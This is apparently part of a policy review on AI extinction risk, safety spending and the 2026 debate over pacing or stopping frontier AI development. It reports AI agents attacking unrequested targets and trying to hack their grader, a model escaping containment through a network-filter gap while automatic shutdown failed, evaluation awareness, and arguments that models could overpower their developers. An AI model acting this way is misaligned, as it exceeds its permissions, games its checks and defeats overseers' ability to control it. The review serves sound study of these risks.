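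No evaluation, red team exercise or audit can currently be used to distinguish an annual extinction risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. Yet if utility is logarithmic, the optimal choice is to use AI for 40 years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one.

A richer version of the model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. This table gives the highest risk worth taking:

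| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because extra wealth soon adds little to people's happiness. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because a person who might die from AI might otherwise have died from cancer. The results in the last column rest on the strong assumption that AI doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

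*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a much stricter answer. With 30 percent growth, a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The acceptable risk therefore ranges from about a quarter of a percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the assumptions, which makes these models nearly useless for setting a threshold, although they are good for showing which assumptions matter.

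They also treat the risk as fixed. Jones notes that investing in safety may lower the risk, and that delaying the use of AI until the risk can't fall any further may be best.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The intuition is that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

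His baseline assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction, with the risk arising once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that future generations have no value. Even so, the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

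Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, while METR recently raised about $71 million. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, not only testing, but the gap is so large that his inputs could be badly wrong without closing it.

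However, the best amount was zero in 33 percent of the simulations. Under Jones's rule, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is above 1. These are the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives at stake as a multiple of annual GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

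The case for a large budget therefore depends on whether safety work reduces risk. Evaluations can help even when they don't stop a release, by showing which safeguards are worth paying for. If a developer learns that its second filter catches nothing the first one missed, it can spend the money on something else.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast society should adopt a new technology. In their model, a technology that speeds up growth might also cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't return to the old technology and keep suffering damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up adoption later.

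Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disaster-prone and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage in each sector is one to five times that sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The technology that adds more growth should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its abilities, and because a delay matters relatively little when people will be so rich in the future.

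In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varies by sector would correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler policy is to ban the technology temporarily, only in the sectors where it could do the most harm. This gives some theoretical support to aiming restrictions at specific dangers. *Dark Speculation* objects that the model requires some idea of the damage in advance but doesn't explain how anyone would get it.

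For assurance, the most important assumption is that society learns only by waiting. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 percent chance that the technology is disaster-prone falls to about 8 percent. If a test could detect a disaster-prone technology 60 percent of the time and never flagged a safe one, a clean result would immediately lower the chance to about 9 percent, as much as 18 years of waiting would. Nobody has a test that sensitive for unknown disasters, but even a much weaker one could save years. Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

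### What customers give up

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) measures how much service customers lose or receive late because of safety. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models, and research on safety. Its main numbers come from forecasters' judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, so its results depend on a very pessimistic view.

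In one version, the company first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows its original development path. Its computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so when development restarts it needs a smaller share, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but all of the value they would have received over the first two.

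If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, the cheapest plan of this kind needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Better evidence about which safety research works would therefore be worth a great deal to customers as well as regulators. Gan points out that nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

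## Whether to continue, slow down or stop while the tools are imperfect

Without that measurement, nobody can calculate whether, or how long, developers should wait for safety research to catch up. Developers still have to decide, and the faster progress METR measured at Anthropic makes the decision harder. Does using all five tools still justify going ahead if models improve faster than the means of checking them?

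The Trump administration wants AI development to continue and trusts companies to check themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow it down so that checking can keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think ordinary regulation and a more resilient society can manage the risks.

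### Continuing under voluntary checks

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it. On this view, companies already have good reason to be careful because customers avoid products they don't trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the White House meeting that "safety is how trust is earned". The voluntary accord that six companies signed there refers vaguely to future laws, so the government could still get tougher, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5.

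This works only if a company will act on a bad test result even when that costs it money and its rivals keep going. The evidence is mixed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed some of their work without a law requiring it, so self-policing does achieve something, though each company still decides how long to wait and when it has done enough.

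### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two developments changed his mind about the speed of AI development. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

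His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
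3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because developers had no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

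This is a good argument that time is worth more now, because researchers could have learned little from suppressing a model's awareness of being tested when models seldom noticed tests. It is weaker support for the claim that a year or two would be enough, since Amodei doesn't estimate how quickly alignment research reduces the risk.

Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

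The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become mandatory. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

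Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the last two points but objects to the premise of Amodei's essay. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that careful safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but argues that this doesn't show careful management will be enough for superintelligence.

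Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of setting an example that competitors feel they have to match. Amodei says this works best for the leading company, and acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate, so in his view the strategy hurries rivals towards superintelligence and only gets them to copy a standard that is too low in return. His criticism is fair, because Amodei's main evidence is that rivals become interested in a safety practice after losing recruits over it. This shows that practices spread, but not that they are good enough.

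### What the companies have paused

On August 18, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. The pause lasted two weeks, though the company kept its largest planned run on hold.

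The next pause followed another escape. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. The pause had to include evaluations because running a powerful agent in a test environment it can escape is dangerous.

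Work resumed on October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The figure is the company's own, but an auditor could test it, and a pause ought to produce testable results like this.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research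 on making later models more capable.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle the question.

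### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods during those six weeks, so the training run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The forecast covers only timing, so it leaves out any benefit from better security or from persuading other companies to slow down.

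Longer or broader restrictions do more in the group's modelling:

| Measure | Main assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Developers keep to it as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
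| 60 to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research | It starts in January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

The first three estimates come from Lifland and are medians of very wide ranges. The last is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also for the AI Futures Project. The group favours a much longer slowdown, so small numbers for Anthropic's measures support its case. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result, but not independently, because they use the same group's model. They explain that a waiting period achieves so little because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

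Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would give up half its lead by pausing for six weeks, yet dangerous capabilities might arrive only days later. The more serious problem for Amodei is that he wants an extra year or two, and on these estimates the 60-day wait he proposes would provide only about four months.

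### The antitrust obstacle

A company that slows down alone loses ground. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky because it restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

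Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including those two. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that much of the alleged coordination consists of executives publicly endorsing Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-making companies could itself get everyone killed.

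The Trump administration is also suspicious, and has described the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry is reasonable, since a pact that limits progress would also protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. Most of the specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over waivers implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

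Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement between companies to slow down, but much less of one to shared safety research. It doesn't prevent a company from pausing on its own, or Congress from imposing the same limit on everyone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The administration's position is harder to defend, because if it opposes both binding limits and an antitrust exemption, companies can slow down only on their own, which is when doing so hurts them most.

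### Letting tests set the pace

One way to slow down would be to continue until a model fails its safety case. OpenAI has moved in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration.

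Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on this method. Even if a magic box could infallibly predict whether releasing a given model would cause harm, using only the box to set the pace would be a mistake, because a foreign government could steal the model, or the research behind it, before any release. Waiting to slow down until the box predicts harm would also be like driving at full speed toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects.

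Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and dangerous development could continue with official approval.

Westover would start with cruder limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. A cap on computing is another option. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log all its computing work, classify the work that makes models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. How a company uses its chips is far easier to verify than whether a model has good intentions. People would still argue about the classification, because a lot of safety research also makes models more useful.

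Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a set level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but point out that companies could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and still be dangerous.

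Crude limits may hold back useful and harmless work for too long. Westover mentions this problem only for safety cases, but it applies at least as much to a fixed cap, which stays the same whether or not a particular model is safe.

### The case for stopping

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better tests of this kind would not solve the problem. Developers train a model until it behaves well in training rather than designing its goals, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. They can test the model safely only while it is too weak to overpower them, so good results don't show what a model would do once it was strong enough to succeed. If a model that strong did try to overpower them, nobody would get to repair it and try again.

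Evaluation awareness is a mild version of the same problem, and Westover's doubts about safety cases raise a similar concern. Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the only sensible thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

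The argument is convincing about what tests can't prove, but much less convincing about how likely disaster is. A developer may be unable to prove that a system is safe even if it is. Abilities may also rise gradually enough for weaker systems to fail in visible and survivable ways, as the Hugging Face incident arguably shows. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that fixes for those failures may not work on a much stronger system.

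The main practical difficulty is that a ban has to cover everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would put even small clusters of advanced chips under monitoring, and they accept that countries might have to use force to enforce it. If only the careful countries obeyed, the others would take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to argue that Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone if things have an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in front and 60 percent without it. But those numbers still leave a 20 percent chance of disaster with Anthropic in front, which is also a reason to want everyone to stop.

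Lifland proposes a compromise in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he thinks Amodei pays too little attention to an international deal.

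### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society would have time to notice problems with AI and respond, and they reject the premise that superintelligence is about to escape control. They separate progress in building models from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform factories. They expect hospitals and power companies to be even slower to hand over important decisions to AI, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee their work.

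They also think that many defences belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can block the message either way. They would spend more on such defences, on incident reporting and on protecting whistleblowers. These measures help whatever AI turns out to be like, whereas restricting AI to a few companies could leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Their position is compatible with a lot of checking, and Narayanan signed the open letter calling for embedded evaluators.

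The events of 2026 count against the part of this argument about slow adoption. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so the caution of hospitals and banks offered no protection. AI companies also adopt their own models very quickly, including to build the next ones. On the other hand, the escape in September involved a gap in a network filter and a shutdown that didn't work, which are ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies. Resilience is useful against damage that society can recover from, but it wouldn't help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a disaster that kills everyone.

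### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Much of this dispute is about facts. If AI soon automates its own research, as Amodei and the AI Futures Project fear, institutions will have little time to adapt. If laboratories run into bottlenecks, Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable becomes more plausible. METR's measurements are directly relevant to which of these is more likely.

Whether tests can detect a dangerous model is also a factual question, but a harder one to answer. Researchers could plant flaws in increasingly capable models, have the same weaker auditors search for them, and see whether the detection rate falls as the gap in ability grows. A steep fall would support Yudkowsky and Soares. A steady rate would be encouraging, but it couldn't show whether auditors would find flaws in a system far more capable than any tested.

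The choice also depends on what rivals do. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which seems to leave little room for delay. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. A long enough pause by American companies will show whether Chinese progress slows as well.

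People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough illustration, if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

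That is a low bar, and it would be even lower for someone who counted future generations. Most people who take extinction seriously would expect a well-used year of delay to clear it. Those who oppose a delay usually doubt that the danger is real, or think that waiting would help a more reckless developer. If waiting instead raised the chance of extinction, it would be worse on both counts. Much of the apparent disagreement about values is therefore about what a delay would achieve.

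Colleagues who share the same fear can draw different conclusions. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead still working at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. They may disagree about the factual question of whether a careful company at the frontier makes disaster less likely, or about the moral question of whether anyone should take part in something so dangerous.

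Measurements cannot settle who is entitled to accept such a risk on behalf of billions of people who were never asked. However large the benefits, the public has not agreed to a 10 percent chance of extinction in the way a patient can agree to a dangerous operation. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he gives more time for public debate as one reason to slow down.
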